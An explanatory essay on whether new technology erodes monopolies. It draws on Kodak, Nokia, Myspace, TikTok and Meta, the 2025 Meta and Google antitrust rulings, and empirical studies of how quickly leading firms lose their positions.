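Both sides in the decree case agreed that the product in question was color negative film. Digital cameras played no part in the finding that Kodak had lost its market power. If the courts were right, competition from firms with much the same technology had ended the monopoly before digital photography became a mass market.

Kodak's share of the American market fell from about 90 percent in 1976 to 67 percent in the mid-1990s. In a market of constant size, that would mean losing about a quarter of its sales over nearly two decades. Fuji, the most prominent rival, had only 11 to 12 percent of the market, so Konica, Agfa and 3M together took about as much of the lost share as Fuji did. The law may have helped these rivals a little, because the 1921 decree kept Kodak out of private label film, the fastest-growing part of the market.

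Digital photography then shrank the whole market. In its annual report for 2002, Kodak reported keeping its share of American film sales for the fifth year running. Yet its earnings from photography, before interest and tax, had dropped from $1.43 billion in 2000 to $771 million. Digital cameras caused only part of the drop, since Kodak also blamed a weak economy, and film prices were falling. American film volumes shrank by only about 3 percent in 2002.

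Two years later, other explanations were much less plausible. Kodak (2004) reported that American film volumes had fallen about 17 percent in nine months. It expected a drop of 18 to 20 percent for the full year and perhaps 30 percent in 2005. Even if a firm kept its market share, falls of 19 and then 30 percent would reduce its volume by 43 percent in two years, far more than Kodak's rivals had taken from it in twenty years.

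### How Fujifilm survived

Fujifilm lost the same market but is still in business because it found other uses for its skills. It had learned organic chemistry and how to coat surfaces very precisely by making film. It applied those skills to other complex materials, such as the films in flat-panel displays, and to drugs and cosmetics. Its experience with film was relevant to skin care because film, like skin, contains collagen that has to be protected as it ages.

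Kodak had also tried earlier to build businesses outside photography. Its film research had left it with a library of 500,000 chemical compounds, and in 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling to help turn some of them into medicines. It also made photocopiers. By 1991 copiers and drugs brought in more than two-fifths of its sales, but the copiers made almost no profit and the purchase of Sterling had left Kodak deep in debt. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that only film was producing significant cash, and not enough to fund the other businesses. Kodak sold Sterling in 1994 to concentrate on photography. It had just spun off its chemical business, Eastman Chemical, which later became a major producer of chemicals and plastics.

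With hindsight, Kodak kept the business that digital technology was about to destroy and parted with some that would have outlived it. Few investors in 1994 would have welcomed the opposite choice. The comparison bears on the skeptic's first premise, that dominance rests on a particular technology, because the chemists' knowledge kept its value after film and the plants that made it lost theirs.

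### When Kodak is a useful precedent

Kodak's fall is a guide to another monopoly's future only if outsiders can buy parts for the replacement technology from suppliers that the incumbent doesn't control. Chip makers had many customers besides camera companies, so Kodak could not realistically keep components from its rivals. A dominant firm that makes the scarce component itself, or can buy up most of the supply, is much safer.

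The replacement must also leave the leader without a product like film, which is hard to copy and which customers have to keep buying. If digital cameras had needed such a product and Kodak had owned it, its first place in 2004 might have been the start of a second monopoly. Kodak's monopoly was also easier to erode because customers could leave one at a time. Photographers who bought digital cameras lost nothing if their friends kept using film, unlike people who leave a social network their friends still use.

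Finally, the incumbent's main assets must be of little use in the new market and hard to turn into anything else, as Kodak's coating plants were. A firm whose wealth is in cash or land does not meet this condition. Even a film maker may meet it only partly, since Fujifilm's chemistry had other uses.

Kodak's history gives little reason to expect technology to bring quick relief from a monopoly, even where all these conditions hold. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras 87 years after a court found that Kodak had monopolized photography, and 27 years after Sasson built his prototype. Until then, American photographers had to rely on Kodak's rivals for cheaper film and on the 1954 decree for cheaper developing and printing.

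## Phones, social networks and search: displacement by a new platform

Several platforms that looked unassailable lost their markets within a few years. A platform is a product on which others build or through which groups of users meet, such as an operating system or a social network. People stay on a platform partly because other people do, so they often can't leave one at a time as Kodak's customers could. That ought to make a dominant platform harder to displace than a film maker. In 2025 two American judges cited new technology among their reasons for declining to break up Meta and Google.

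### Why users of a platform stay

A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct if users want to reach each other, as on a telephone network or Facebook. It is indirect if users attract others who improve the product. For example, buyers choose a phone for its apps, and programmers write apps for the phones with the most buyers. A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, such as stored photos or apps that won't run on another phone.

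Suppose a woman has 20 friends on an old social network, and each friend's presence is worth $1 a month to her. A new network has a better design, which is worth $8 a month to each user. If she moves alone, she gives up $20 a month to get $8. If she and all her friends moved together, each would gain $8 a month, but nobody wants to go first. The old network can therefore keep its users even with a worse product.

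Suppose that k of her friends have already moved. Staying is worth 20 − k to her and moving is worth 8 + k, so she gains by moving once k reaches 7. If moving also costs her the equivalent of $5 a month in lost photos and wasted time, she waits until k reaches 9. After that, the network effect works against the incumbent, because each departure makes the old network less useful to the people who remain. A network can therefore seem secure for years and then empty quickly.

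An entrant can start with a small group who mostly care about reaching each other, or offer something worth having even if none of a user's friends are there, so it doesn't need to persuade a third of all users at once. The incumbent's protection is also much weaker if people can use both networks, which economists call multihoming. The woman in the example can then enjoy the new network's 8 without giving up the old one's 20.

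### Nokia and BlackBerry

The Finnish company Nokia sold about 430 million mobile phones in 2007, roughly as many as Motorola, Samsung and Sony Ericsson combined. It estimated that it had 40 percent of the world market for phones and more than half of the market for smartphones. Apple released the first iPhone that year. In January 2008 the German magazine Der Spiegel asked whether Nokia was becoming a "Mobile Monopoly", because its high sales volume lowered its costs and paid for more research than competitors could afford.

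Nokia still had 38.6 percent of the market at the end of 2009, against 16.1 percent for Apple and 3.3 percent for Samsung, according to Ryan Bourne's paper for the Cato Institute. By early 2012 Nokia had fallen to 8.2 percent, and Apple and Samsung together had 53.3 percent. The 2009 and 2012 figures seem to cover smartphones only, since Apple sold far less than a sixth of all phones in 2009. If so, Nokia fell from more than half of the smartphone market to about a twelfth in under five years.

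Nokia had launched its first smartphone in the 1990s and had built prototypes with touchscreens and internet access. But its strength was hardware, and Apple got buyers to compare phones by their software and apps. Google supplied its Android operating system to other manufacturers, so Samsung could sell a phone with plenty of apps without building its own platform. Nokia's low manufacturing costs were a much smaller advantage once buyers cared mainly about software and apps.

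Waller and Sag name BlackBerry alongside Nokia as a former leader that the modern smartphone pushed into obscurity. The Canadian company's phones had small keyboards and were popular for business email. The research firm comScore found that about 42 percent of American smartphone users had a BlackBerry in early 2010, and about 6 percent did at the end of 2012.

BlackBerry had a direct network effect in its messaging service, which worked only between BlackBerry phones until 2013. WhatsApp, launched in 2009, worked on several makes of phone. A BlackBerry owner whose friends used WhatsApp could buy an iPhone and keep messaging them, so people no longer needed BlackBerry's network, even while it remained exclusive.

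Nokia's fall is weaker evidence about network effects than people often assume. Its position in 2007 rested mainly on cheap manufacturing, because few buyers yet chose a phone for its apps. Indirect network effects later became much stronger and protected Apple and Google. Microsoft, which had the money and software skills that Nokia lacked, agreed to buy Nokia's phone business in 2013. But Windows phones had too few apps to attract many buyers, which gave programmers little reason to write more. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase.

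### Myspace and Facebook

Myspace is a better test, because people joined it to reach each other. It opened in 2003, and Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought it two years later for $580 million. In June 2006 it was the most visited website in the United States, ahead of Google. One web-traffic firm estimated that Myspace had 73.4 percent of all visits to social networks in early 2008. That December, 75.9 million Americans used it, about a quarter of the population.

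Facebook overtook Myspace in worldwide users during 2008 and in American visitors by May 2009. By the end of 2009 the Financial Times put Myspace's market share at 30 percent. Bourne attributes the change to Facebook's easier design and less cluttered advertising, and to a tool that found new users' friends from their email contacts. The tool helped with the difficulty in the example above, getting friends to move together.

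Facebook also benefited from starting on college campuses. It opened to Harvard students in 2004, spread to other colleges and admitted the general public in 2006. Students cared far more about their classmates than about the millions of strangers on Myspace, so Facebook could be the more useful network on one campus while it was still tiny nationally.

Facebook beat Myspace at the same kind of service, and no new technology had made social networks less important. Growth in the market also helped Facebook. It had almost 850 million monthly users by the end of 2011, most of whom had probably never used Myspace and so had nothing to give up. Entry is much harder in a mature market, where nearly every potential user already belongs to the incumbent's network.

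### Forecasts that failed and leaders that stayed

Bourne cited Myspace and Nokia as examples of a wider failure to predict that dominant companies would lose their position. Commentators had argued that network effects, economies of scale and tied products would make the leaders of their day very hard to dislodge.

| Leader | What commentators wrote | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo, with about 34 percent of search users in 1997 | Fortune explained in 1998 how Yahoo had won the "search wars" | By June 2000 Yahoo had agreed to use Google's search results |
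| Internet Explorer, with about 88 percent of browser use in 2001 | In 2006 Pai-Ling Yin of Harvard Business School said it was "game over" for new browsers | About 3 percent by 2019 |
| Myspace | In 2007 the Guardian asked whether it would ever lose its monopoly | Facebook led in the United States by May 2009 |
| Nokia | In November 2007 Forbes asked whether anyone could catch it | 8.2 percent by early 2012 |
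| iTunes, with 70 percent of digital music sales in 2010 | The magazine NME asked that year who would break its monopoly | Streaming replaced most downloads |

Yin's forecast was the most carefully reasoned. She argued that Microsoft had beaten Netscape while millions of people were going online for the first time, so it could win new users instead of persuading Netscape users to switch. By 2006 that opportunity had passed. There was also an indirect network effect, because web designers built their sites for Internet Explorer and other browsers worked less well as a result. She didn't foresee that Google would use its popular search engine to promote its own browser, Chrome, or that Microsoft would stop improving Internet Explorer. Microsoft had won the browser market by bundling its browser with Windows, so both times the lead changed, the winner already had a dominant product in a related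 market, an advantage few entrants have.

The list gives good reason to distrust confident forecasts of permanent dominance, but it leaves out any that came true, such as a 2005 forecast that Google would dominate search for another twenty years. Also, three of the five headlines were only questions.

The main objection to the list of displaced firms is that today's leaders have lasted much longer than several of them. Myspace was on top for only a few years. Google has led in search since about 2000, Facebook has been the largest social network since it passed Myspace, and Amazon has led American online retailing since the 1990s. But Nokia was the world's largest phone maker from 1998 to 2012, and Kodak lasted longer than any of these companies.

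Bourne acknowledges the economist Jason Furman's argument that the present leaders may break the pattern because of their scale, their data and their purchases of other companies. For a platform, the purchases are probably the most important. Google bought Android in 2005, before phones mattered much for search, and Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook therefore owned two of the companies most likely to displace it, whereas Nokia and Myspace had to compete with the companies that displaced them. Bourne replies that people now use several networks at once, so no network has its users to itself.

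### How TikTok got round Facebook's network

TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by early 2025. Its algorithm picks videos by strangers to suit each viewer, rather than relying on a network of friends as Facebook did, so new users can enjoy the app from the first day even if they know nobody on it. According to evidence in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, Facebook's owner, more than 70 percent of users' time on TikTok goes to this feed and about 1 percent to the tab for friends' videos.

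Facebook's network had meanwhile lost some of its value. Long-standing users had friend lists full of people they had known ten years earlier, and they increasingly used group chats to talk to the friends they still cared about. TikTok has an indirect network effect because it relies on people to make videos, but this gives it little protection because those people often post the same videos to Instagram and YouTube.

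Meta responded by copying TikTok. It added Reels, short videos by strangers, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and spent about $4 billion on them in 2024. In an experiment, users with Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on Instagram than a control group without them. Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. TikTok therefore did much to displace the product that had made Facebook dominant, but not the company, which could copy the new product quickly and show it to people who already opened its apps every day.

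### Federal Trade Commission v. Meta

The FTC had approved the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but it sued in 2020, alleging that Facebook had bought them to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025.

A crucial question was when Meta had to have been a monopolist. The FTC sued under a law that lets it stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg concluded that the agency had to prove a monopoly in 2025, whatever Meta's position had been in 2012. The FTC argued that a past violation could still be harming competition. Boasberg replied that covering such violations might be sensible, but that Congress had not written the law that way.

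To decide who Meta's competitors were, Boasberg used a standard test of whether a single owner of a group of products could profitably raise their price by about 5 percent. Facebook and Instagram are free, so he asked whether Meta could profitably make them about 5 percent worse, for example by showing more advertisements, or whether too many people would switch to TikTok and YouTube.

There was no direct evidence of this. The closest was an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones, then paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. List compared each app's share of the time they freed up with its share of their time before the payments, since a popular app would pick up some of that time anyway. A ratio above 1 means that people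 turned to the app more than its earlier popularity would predict.

| App | Ratio for people paid to use Facebook less | Ratio for people paid to use Instagram less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 4 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

These results were very damaging to the FTC's case because it had included Snapchat in Meta's market but excluded TikTok and YouTube. India's ban on TikTok in 2020 gave similar evidence. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries where use of Meta's apps had followed the same trend before the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while the comparison group showed no change. Time on Instagram had risen 150 percent in India and about 25 percent in the comparison group.

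The FTC replied that Meta was in two markets, like a town's only supermarket that also sells pet food. A pet shop competes with it for some customers but does not hold down the price of groceries. Boasberg rejected this because people had moved time from Facebook to TikTok before Meta offered Reels, so they must have been giving up something else, including friends' posts. The FTC also warned, as the government had in Kodak's case, that a monopolist's customers look ready to leave because its price is already too high. Boasberg doubted that this applied to Meta's advertisements. Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7 percent more time there, while Meta estimated that users who took up TikTok used Facebook 17 to 26 percent less.

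There is strong evidence that TikTok competes hard for people's time, but weaker evidence that it limits how Meta can treat users who mainly want to see family photos, since time on TikTok doesn't replace those photos. List's figures show that the closest substitute for Facebook was Instagram, which Meta owns. Boasberg did not have to decide whether Meta's purchase of Instagram was unlawful, because he found that Meta had no current monopoly.

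This only partly supports the skeptic. Technology seems to have ended whatever monopoly Meta had, but the ruling doesn't settle how long the monopoly lasted or whether the purchases prolonged it. The timing rule also benefits a defendant whose market changes during a long case.

The FTC has appealed. Meta responded in August that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has also urged the appeals court not to revive the suit.

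### The Google search remedies

In his September 2025 opinion on remedies for Google's unlawful search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google's conduct had "frozen" the search market for over ten years and that Google was still dominant. But he thought AI chatbots might "prove to be game changers", and saw this as a reason for the court to hold back. Bloomberg's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) quotes him as writing that generative AI "changed the course of this case".

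Mehta had reasons besides AI for rejecting harsher remedies. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once, and its Android operating system later if other remedies failed. NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* reported that Mehta thought this "overreached" because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive contracts but still let Google pay Apple and others to make it the default search engine, because he feared that banning the payments would badly hurt the phone makers and browser developers that depended on the money.

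Letting Google keep paying for default positions is the weakest part of the ruling if the aim is for new technology to erode its monopoly. Gilbert and Newbery's argument about patents applies here too, since a default position is worth more to a company with a monopoly to protect than to a newcomer. Google can therefore often outbid a rival even without an exclusive contract. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states that joined the suit told the appeals court that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

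Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than earlier search companies had been, because hundreds of billions of dollars were flowing into AI products that threatened traditional search. He also promised to reconsider a payment ban "if competition is not substantially restored", according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. His final judgment in December 2025 limited default contracts to one year, so a rival can bid again within a year.

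In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

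### Whether chatbots have taken business from Google

Google's revenue from search was still growing at the end of 2025, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the last quarter of that year, Google took in about $63 billion from search and related advertising, 17 percent more than a year earlier. Bourne put its share of searches worldwide at 92 percent in 2019, and it was still around 90 percent in 2025, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter.

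Google's share of searches can't show whether chatbots are displacing it, because the figure only compares search engines with each other. When somebody asks a chatbot instead of searching, the query isn't counted and Google's percentage stays the same. Kodak likewise kept its share of American film sales for five years while digital cameras began to shrink the whole market. A fall in the number of searches would be a better early sign, and there was one hint of this in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time, and blamed AI. Google responded that its total number of searches was still growing, including those from Apple devices.

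Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence, since Kodak's earnings from photography had already dropped by almost half at a similar stage. But it can also lag behind, because many questions that people take to chatbots, such as help with homework, never attracted much advertising, and Google can earn more from the searches that remain. On the evidence up to 2025, chatbots had changed what Google offered but had not yet reduced its search revenue.

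Google has also built one of the most popular chatbots. Its parent company, Alphabet, said on October 28, 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Google's position is more like Conner's in disk drives than Nokia's in phones, because its search users want much the same thing from a chatbot. It still faces a replacement effect, since a chatbot that answers directly leaves less room for the advertisements that pay for search. If people stop using search engines anyway, Google may lose its search monopoly and still be one of the largest suppliers of what they use instead.

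## How often and how quickly leading firms are displaced

IBM and Kodak are famous partly because they lost their dominance, so a collection of well-known cases exaggerates how often leading firms are displaced. Looking only at today's giants creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out the giants that were displaced. Many of those that remain are very old, which has led some observers to conclude that corporate giants are hard to displace.

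The skeptic's fifth premise is that displacement comes soon enough to undo the harm a monopoly does. To test it, a researcher has to list the firms that led at the start of a period, whatever happened to them later, and count how many still led at the end.

Counts of displaced firms depend on which industries a list covers. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found that only 52 companies from Fortune magazine's 1955 list of the 500 largest were still on it in 2020. Mind Matters (2021) quotes its conclusion that nearly nine in ten were "gone, merged, reorganized, or contracted". But the 1955 list covered only manufacturing and mining companies, while the modern one also includes banks, retailers and companies in all other industries, so a manufacturer could keep its rank among manufacturers and still drop off the list.

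Most of the available studies rank firms by size, which is easier to measure than market power but does not always match it. A supermarket chain can have huge sales but a thin profit margin and little power over prices, because its customers can shop elsewhere. A small company with the only drug for a rare disease has a great deal of market power despite modest sales. A firm can also fall in a size ranking because other industries have grown, even if its own customers depend on it as much as ever.

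### Counting survivors among the largest firms

To make the groups comparable, *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compared the 388 manufacturing and mining companies in Fortune's 2018 list of a thousand with the 388 largest of 1955. It found that 21 percent of the 1955 firms were still in the 2018 group, about twice the share in the popular count.

Another 21 percent survived only as part of a company that had bought them and was itself on the 2018 list. Foreign firms, which Fortune's list excludes, had bought a further 22 percent. It isn't obvious how many of these acquired firms to count as displaced. PepsiCo bought Quaker Oats, which had not lost its business to a new technology. U.S. Steel bought National Steel in a bankruptcy sale, so National Steel hardly counts as a survivor.

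The longest comparison, *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms* (Faccio and McConnell, 2025), uses old business directories to identify the 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries around 1910, ranked by book equity (the value of the owners' stake according to the accounts). According to Faccio and McConnell's summary of the results, 13.6 percent of those firms were still among their country's 20 largest in 2018. From 2000 to 2018, 43.8 percent of top-20 firms stayed in the top 20.

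The 13.6 percent may be slightly too low, because Faccio and McConnell assumed that any firm they couldn't trace had closed. It is also an average over firms of very different sizes. In an earlier draft, they estimated that a firm one standard deviation larger than average in 1910 had a 20.5 percent chance of still being in the top 20 a century later. The most dominant firms may therefore last longer than the averages suggest.

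### Turning survival into an annual rate

Survival over 18 years can't be compared directly with survival over 108. Suppose that leading firms drop out at a constant rate of m per year, as in Aghion and Howitt's model. The share left after T years is then e^(−mT), which gives

m = −ln(share left) / T.

For 2000 to 2018, m is −ln(0.438) / 18, or about 4.6 percent a year. The table gives m for the other samples and the time it would take for half the firms to drop out at each rate.

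| Sample | Share left | Years | Average loss per year | Half gone after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 largest firms in each country, 2000–2018 (Faccio and McConnell) | 43.8% | 18 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 388 largest U.S. industrial firms, 1955–2018 (Ma and colleagues) | 21% | 63 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| The same firms, counting those whose buyers are on the 2018 list | 42% | 63 | 1.4% | 50 years |
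| 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries, about 1910–2018 (Faccio and McConnell) | 13.6% | 108 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Even the fastest of these rates is slow. Half the leading firms in the first row lose their place in slightly more than the thirteen years that the government's suit against IBM lasted.

These rates are only a rough guide to how long monopolies last, because they measure how long firms stay very large. A firm may lose its market power long before it drops off a list of the largest. Kodak was still very large when the courts found that it no longer had market power in film. The reverse also happens, as when IBM lost its position at the top of the computer industry but kept its lead in mainframes.

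### Why the rate falls over longer periods

The annual rate of displacement is 4.6 percent over 18 years and 1.8 percent over 108. The measured rate would be lower over a longer period even if the pace of displacement had stayed the same, so these figures don't show that displacement has sped up since 1910.

The main reason is that some firms are more fragile than others. Suppose half of all leading firms have a 10 percent risk of dropping out each year and the other half a 1 percent risk. The average annual loss is then 3.8 percent over 18 years, 2.1 percent over 63 years and 1.6 percent over 108 years. The average falls, even though no firm's risk has changed, because the fragile firms tend to drop out early. After 18 years, five in six of the remaining firms are durable. If real firms differ this much, a company that has led for decades is less likely to fall next year than the overall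 average implies.

It is uncertain how much firms differ in durability. Van Esbroeck (2025), in *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization*, studied large firms in several countries and found that those with a long history at the top are only slightly more likely to stay there. Their exact rank also made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with Faccio and McConnell's finding about size. If Van Esbroeck is right, sorting into fragile and durable firms explains only part of the fall in the rate.

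Some firms also drop out and come back, and a study that compares only the start and end dates counts them as survivors. Peter Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra found that 1,004 consumer brands regained first place within three quarters of losing it between 2003 and 2008, according to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*. Only 219 did so over the next thirteen quarters, and four in the two quarters after that. Very short studies will therefore record many displacements that are soon reversed, but comebacks are too rare after the first year to explain much of the difference between 18 years and 108.

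The samples also differ because Faccio and McConnell ranked firms by book equity and Ma and colleagues ranked them by sales. A firm that slips from 20th place to 21st counts as displaced from the top 20, even though its position has barely changed. In a small country, the 20th-largest firm may not be very large. The years after 2000 may also have been unusually turbulent, and data from a single period can't show whether they were.

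### The generation born around 1900

Ma and colleagues also found that the largest American industrial firms in 1917, 1955 and 2018 mostly came from the same generation, founded between about 1880 and 1920. As a result, the median age of a top industrial firm rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. This makes the high turnover in their lists look less like creative destruction.

Of the 388 industrial firms on the 2018 list, 137 were founded between 1880 and 1920, but only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. Ma and colleagues call the other 87 late bloomers. They include Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox. About 300 firms on the 2018 list had not been on the 1955 list, so more than a quarter of the newcomers were already between 35 and 75 years old in 1955. These older firms do not fit well with the usual picture of displacement, in which a young firm arrives with a new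 technology.

To explain the pattern, Ma and colleagues start with a standard model in which a firm with productivity z and n workers produces

y = zn^θ.

The exponent θ, which is less than 1, measures how well the firm's technology works on a large scale. If θ is 0.7, doubling the workforce raises output by 62 percent. If it is 0.9, output rises by 87 percent, so a productive firm has much more reason to grow. Each firm starts with a lasting advantage or disadvantage, and luck then moves its productivity up or down. Very young firms are rare at the top because they haven't had time to grow, and very old ones are rare because most have had bad luck by then. But the mix of ages never changes in this basic version, although it did change in American manufacturing.

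Two additions produce the special generation. First, the cost of adopting a more scalable, capital-intensive technology falls sharply between 1860 and 1900, and only new firms can adopt it because existing organizations are too rigid. Second, firms become more efficient with experience. A firm founded in 1900 therefore has better technology than older firms and fifty more years of experience than a firm founded in 1950, which can use the same technology. Ordinary luck keeps changing which companies lead, which is why so few names appear on both lists.

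Ma and colleagues also tested two rival explanations in the model. If rapid growth in demand for manufactured goods had created the dominant generation, most of its firms would have been founded in the 1960s, shortly before that growth ended. If rising entry costs had protected firms founded around 1900 from later ones, something else would have had to eliminate the older firms. In the model, that happens only with so much turmoil that no top firm of 1955 would still have been at the top in 2018.

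Comparisons with other countries support the technological explanation. German industry has a similar generation of firms from around 1900, but British industry doesn't. Alfred Chandler, a historian of big business, argued that German and American entrepreneurs invested much more heavily in large-scale production than British ones did. The similarity between Germany and the United States also makes a purely American cause, such as a particular regulation, less likely.

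In retailing, by contrast, new generations of firms have kept displacing old ones. The median age of the 50 largest American retailers and wholesalers was 62 in 1956 and 75 in 2018. Only nine of the mid-1950s top 50 were still there in 2018, a loss of nearly 3 percent a year. Leading manufacturers were displaced almost as quickly, so the two sectors differ mainly in which firms replaced the old leaders. Ma and colleagues found no sign in retailing of the advantage from experience, possibly because competitors can copy a shop more easily than a factory.

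This evidence both supports and weakens the skeptic's case. Individual leaders do fall, but when a technology rewards scale and experience, the firms that adopt it first can supply most of the leaders for the next hundred years. Service companies may be following the same pattern. The median age of the largest ones rose from 31 in 1995 to 43 in 2018, although Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to know.

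### Political connections

Schumpeter made an exception for monopolies supported by public authority, and Faccio and McConnell's evidence suggests that this exception matters. They counted a firm as politically connected if one of its senior officers, directors or large shareholders was a government minister or a member of parliament. Between 2000 and 2018, connected firms were more than twice as likely as others to stay among their country's 20 largest. In the draft's estimates, a connection around 1910 raised a firm's chance of still being in the top 20 a century later by 11.5 percentage points, an increase nearly as large as the average firm's overall chance.

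Connected firms' profits and productivity were no higher than their competitors', and if anything lower, which suggests that they weren't simply better firms. The connections helped mainly in countries that restricted both foreign trade and cross-border capital flows, and either restriction alone wasn't enough. This makes sense if a protected firm can lose its market either to imports or to a domestic rival with foreign funding.

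Faccio and McConnell's best attempt to separate cause from correlation uses Italian laws and decrees of 1943 and 1944 that cut firms' ties to the fascist regime. Large firms that lost their connections this way became much more likely to lose their positions. The firms did not choose the timing, which helps isolate the effect of losing connections. But Italy was at war, and firms close to the regime may also have lost government orders and factories.

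Innovation did little to explain which leading firms of 1910 lasted, but Faccio and McConnell measured it crudely for that period, counting a firm as innovative if it worked in one of a few new fields, such as electricity, chemicals or motor cars. When they used patents and research spending instead, they found that innovation helped firms stay on top between 2000 and 2018, though less than size or political connections did.

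Most of this fits a skeptical view of antitrust, since it suggests that leaders fall when governments stop protecting them. It gives less support to the view that lawful dominance ends on its own, because a very large firm can afford to cultivate politicians, and in many countries it can do so legally. Leading firms can also keep their positions for a long time in open economies. Faccio and McConnell cite a 2008 study by Kathy Fogel, Randall Morck and Bernard Yeung, who followed the ten largest businesses in 44 countries for about two decades. In a large fraction of those countries, including the United States, the leaders mostly stayed in place, and such countries tended to grow more slowly.

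### Leaders of a single industry

How often firms lose the lead in their own industry is more useful for studying monopoly than turnover in a national ranking, which mixes steelmakers with banks. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) estimated the chance that a US firm among the top four in its industry by sales would drop out of the top four. This displacement rate rose for several decades from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) puts the rate at half its 2000 level.

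A leading bank's chance of losing its place within four years fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s. The four largest banks' share of the market rose from 14 percent in 1997 to 20 percent by 2023.

Bessen and colleagues attribute the decline in displacement to software that leading firms write or commission for their own use. Walmart's systems track more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stocks quickly when demand changes. Big banks use records of customers' transactions to tailor credit offers. A new competitor may have a better idea but no comparable system, and it can't buy one because the leaders don't sell theirs. Top firms' spending on such software rose sharply around 2000, just as displacement began to fall.

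Other explanations fit the timing less well. Michel, who summarized the research for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then held steady at about 0.6 a year. Lobbying did not explain the change either. Bessen and colleagues think the link to software is probably causal. If it is, technology has been protecting leaders for the past quarter-century, which weakens the skeptic's second premise more than a few long-lived monopolies would. Bessen sees a remedy in firms selling access to their systems, as Amazon did when it began renting out its computing infrastructure.

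There is also evidence of a wider slowdown. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, covering scientific papers, patents, products, music and art. Most report a decline in disruptiveness, with notable exceptions.

Van Esbroeck, by contrast, found that turnover among the largest American firms has increased since 1950. The different dates may explain part of the disagreement, since an increase from 1950 to 2000 could outweigh a later fall. Van Esbroeck also used lists of the largest firms in the whole economy, including the Fortune 500. A company can drop off the Fortune 500 while staying in the top four of a shrinking industry, much as Kodak kept its share of American film sales when photographers began to abandon film. Bessen and colleagues' measure would record no displacement in such a case, even though a new technology was destroying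 the market. The decline they found is therefore good evidence that fewer firms lose to rivals in their own industry, but weaker evidence about displacement from outside it.

The openness of market leaders' positions to challenge has changed less in Europe. Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues (2025) examined 15 European countries between 2000 and 2019 in *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, a study for the OECD. They defined markets more narrowly than most earlier researchers, accounted for whether firms compete nationally or across borders, and treated companies in the same business group as one. Leaders' positions were about as open to challenge in 2019 as in 2000, with some signs that they had become less so.

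Data on brands are narrower still. Golder, Irwin and Mitra recorded the leading brand in 125 categories of consumer product in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. From one of those years to the next, the leader kept first place in 66 percent of cases. A different brand replaced it in about 30 percent, and in 4 percent a former leader returned. The gaps between the years ranged from five to forty-one years, which implies that between 3 and 8 percent of leaders lost first place each year, depending on how many of the observations came from the short gaps.

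That is faster than most of the rates for large firms, as expected, since losing first place is easier than dropping out of a top 20 or a top four. But the brand study leaves out most of the cases the skeptic cares about, because Golder, Irwin and Mitra dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens. The maker of the leading typewriter, for example, lost its market to the computer while its brand was still first in typewriters.

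### How long high profits last

Early studies of profits by management scholars suggested that leading firms rarely keep their lead. In *Sustained competitive advantage* (2002), Wiggins and Ruefli studied 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Very few performed much better than their competitors, and those that did very rarely kept it up for long. In *Schumpeter's ghost* (2005), they found that such an advantage had become harder to sustain in a broad range of industries, not just in high technology. Firms that stayed ahead increasingly did so through a series of short advantages.

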